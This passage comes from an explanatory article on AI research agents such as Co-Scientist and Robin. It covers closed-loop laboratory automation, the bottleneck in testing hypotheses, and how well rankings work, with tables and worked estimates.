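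Schmidgall named two remaining problems: papers that describe a method different from the one in the code, and selective reporting. Both are hard to catch by matching numbers to logs. If the code ran ten experiments and the paper reports only the best one, every number in the paper still matches the logs. The check would also be harder to apply in biology, where a log can show that an instrument recorded a value but not that someone used the right cells.

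The extended system's safety filter rejected 98.7% of harmful research directions, so about one in 77 got through. This rate is more informative than the *Nature* paper's report that the earlier system passed its test. Missing a harmful direction also matters more once the system can plan experiments and control equipment.

### Closing the loop

In a closed loop, the system uses results to choose the next experiment without needing a person to interpret them first. The idea is older than language models. Ding and colleagues describe a "Robot Scientist" that was already forming hypotheses about yeast genes, testing them and interpreting the results two decades ago. Its successor, Adam, made new discoveries about yeast by itself, and a later machine, Eve, looked for new uses for drugs.

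Those machines worked on narrow problems and kept their hypotheses in a form a computer could trace. Language models can take on much broader questions, but their loops are often weaker. Ding and colleagues found nine closed-loop systems in a sample drawn mainly from computing research. Seven only re-ran their procedure mechanically, and an eighth was supported only by its developers' own claims. The ninth had an external check on its results, but it predated language-model agents.

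Zitnik and four co-authors take a similar view of medicine in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (2026), calling the loop from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis "still often anecdotal".

An AI system can also run and analyse experiments without choosing the research question. In *Autonomous Quantum Transport Measurements of 2D Semiconductors by an AI Agent*, Bauer, Whalen and colleagues (2026) gave an agent brief instructions for studying thin devices made of molybdenum disulfide. In campaigns lasting up to six days, the agent planned the measurements, operated the low-temperature instruments, analysed the data and wrote a report. It measured how strongly an electron's spin affects its energy in a single layer, and mapped the electronic phases of a double layer.

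Co-Scientist also grew molybdenum disulfide. A laboratory could in principle use measurements of one film's electrical behaviour to change the recipe for the next. Someone would still have to turn each film into a working device by hand, which is delicate work.

Google Research's *Grounding AI agents in biological reality* presents Google's test of a closed loop in biochemistry. 张 (2026) reports in *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试* that agents designed molecules, had a liquid-handling robot test them, read the results and adjusted the next round. A framework called VERID keeps a digital copy of the workbench, including the position of the robot's arm, the liquid in each well and the remaining pipette tips. Before sending a command, it checks for problems such as a collision or a pipette about to draw up air.

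A screen involving the protein myoglobin shows why such a loop needs good controls. The system appeared to have found better molecules, but controls added later showed that they did not really recognise their target. The system then changed its design rules, and the next round went better. Without the controls, it would have spent later rounds improving a false signal, and a faster loop would only have produced more false results.

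Google calls the work a research prototype. Scientists still review the molecular sequences, check the plans and watch the robot. Alongside the Co-Scientist and Robin papers, *Nature* ran an editorial titled "Why AI cannot do good science without humans", and so far every system here has needed people. Agents have taken over much of the reading and analysis, but people still load samples and notice when something at the bench looks wrong.

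### When testing is slow

The survey by Codreanu and colleagues found that many scientists already have a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. Google DeepMind calls this kind of problem a validation bottleneck. Agents have made conjectures easy to produce, but refuting them still takes laboratory space, money and time.

How much a faster system helps depends on where the time goes:

time per cycle = time to propose + time to test + time to analyse

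Suppose a biology project spends 10 days choosing a hypothesis, 80 days testing it and 10 days analysing the data. Choosing the hypothesis in one day shortens the project from 100 days to 91. Cutting the analysis to one day as well, as a system like Robin might, shortens it to 82. In materials science, a recipe might take three days to prepare and one day to run, so preparing it in minutes would make the whole process almost four times as fast.

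More hypotheses can also help a slow laboratory by giving it better ones to choose from, but only if the ranking is good. Imagine that a laboratory can test ten hypotheses a year and that one in ten of those the system writes is right. It tests the ten with the highest scores. If the scores of right and wrong hypotheses follow bell curves of equal width, the average number of successes is about:

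| Accuracy of the ranking (AUC) | 20 hypotheses to choose from | 100 hypotheses | 1,000 hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (chance) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.6 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.6 | 9.2 |

Co-Scientist's reviews reached an AUC of about 0.6 on the paper QA benchmark. At that level, writing 50 times as many hypotheses yields about one more success a year, whereas at an AUC of 0.9 it would yield seven more. The table also assumes that the extra hypotheses are as varied as the first 20, which is optimistic. A laboratory with a long queue would therefore gain much more from better judgement than from faster writing.

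Extra hypotheses also take time to check before they reach the laboratory. Vivek Natarajan, one of Co-Scientist's leaders, told Google DeepMind that a single hallucinated claim on page 10 can invalidate an entire output. Finding that claim can require an expert, whose time is also scarce.

Mathematicians can avoid part of this problem because a computer can check a formal proof. Even so, Thang Luong, who works on mathematical AI at Google DeepMind, expects "proof indigestion" as machines produce results faster than people can review them. Biology has no equivalent of a proof checker, and cells take time to grow no matter how quickly a robot can handle them.

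Scientists might make better use of abundant hypotheses by choosing experiments that test many at once. If 40 of 100 ALS hypotheses assume that stress modifies Nup62, a single experiment testing that assumption could rule out all 40. Co-Scientist already splits hypotheses into assumptions during deep verification, so it could count how many hypotheses depend on each assumption. Zitnik and her co-authors suggest that AI could keep a record linking each result to the hypothesis behind it, while scientists choose which experiments to run. With such a record, a negative result would also count against every other hypothesis that shared the failed assumption.

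The other remedy is more laboratory capacity. Google DeepMind has built a laboratory inside the Francis Crick Institute in London, and it gives some independent scientists access to Co-Scientist and funding for experiments. The US National Science Foundation has committed $100 million to a network of automated laboratories. Google DeepMind acknowledges that such laboratories are expensive, suit only some fields and are at an early stage, so for now most scientists will have to test Co-Scientist's hypotheses in their own laboratories.
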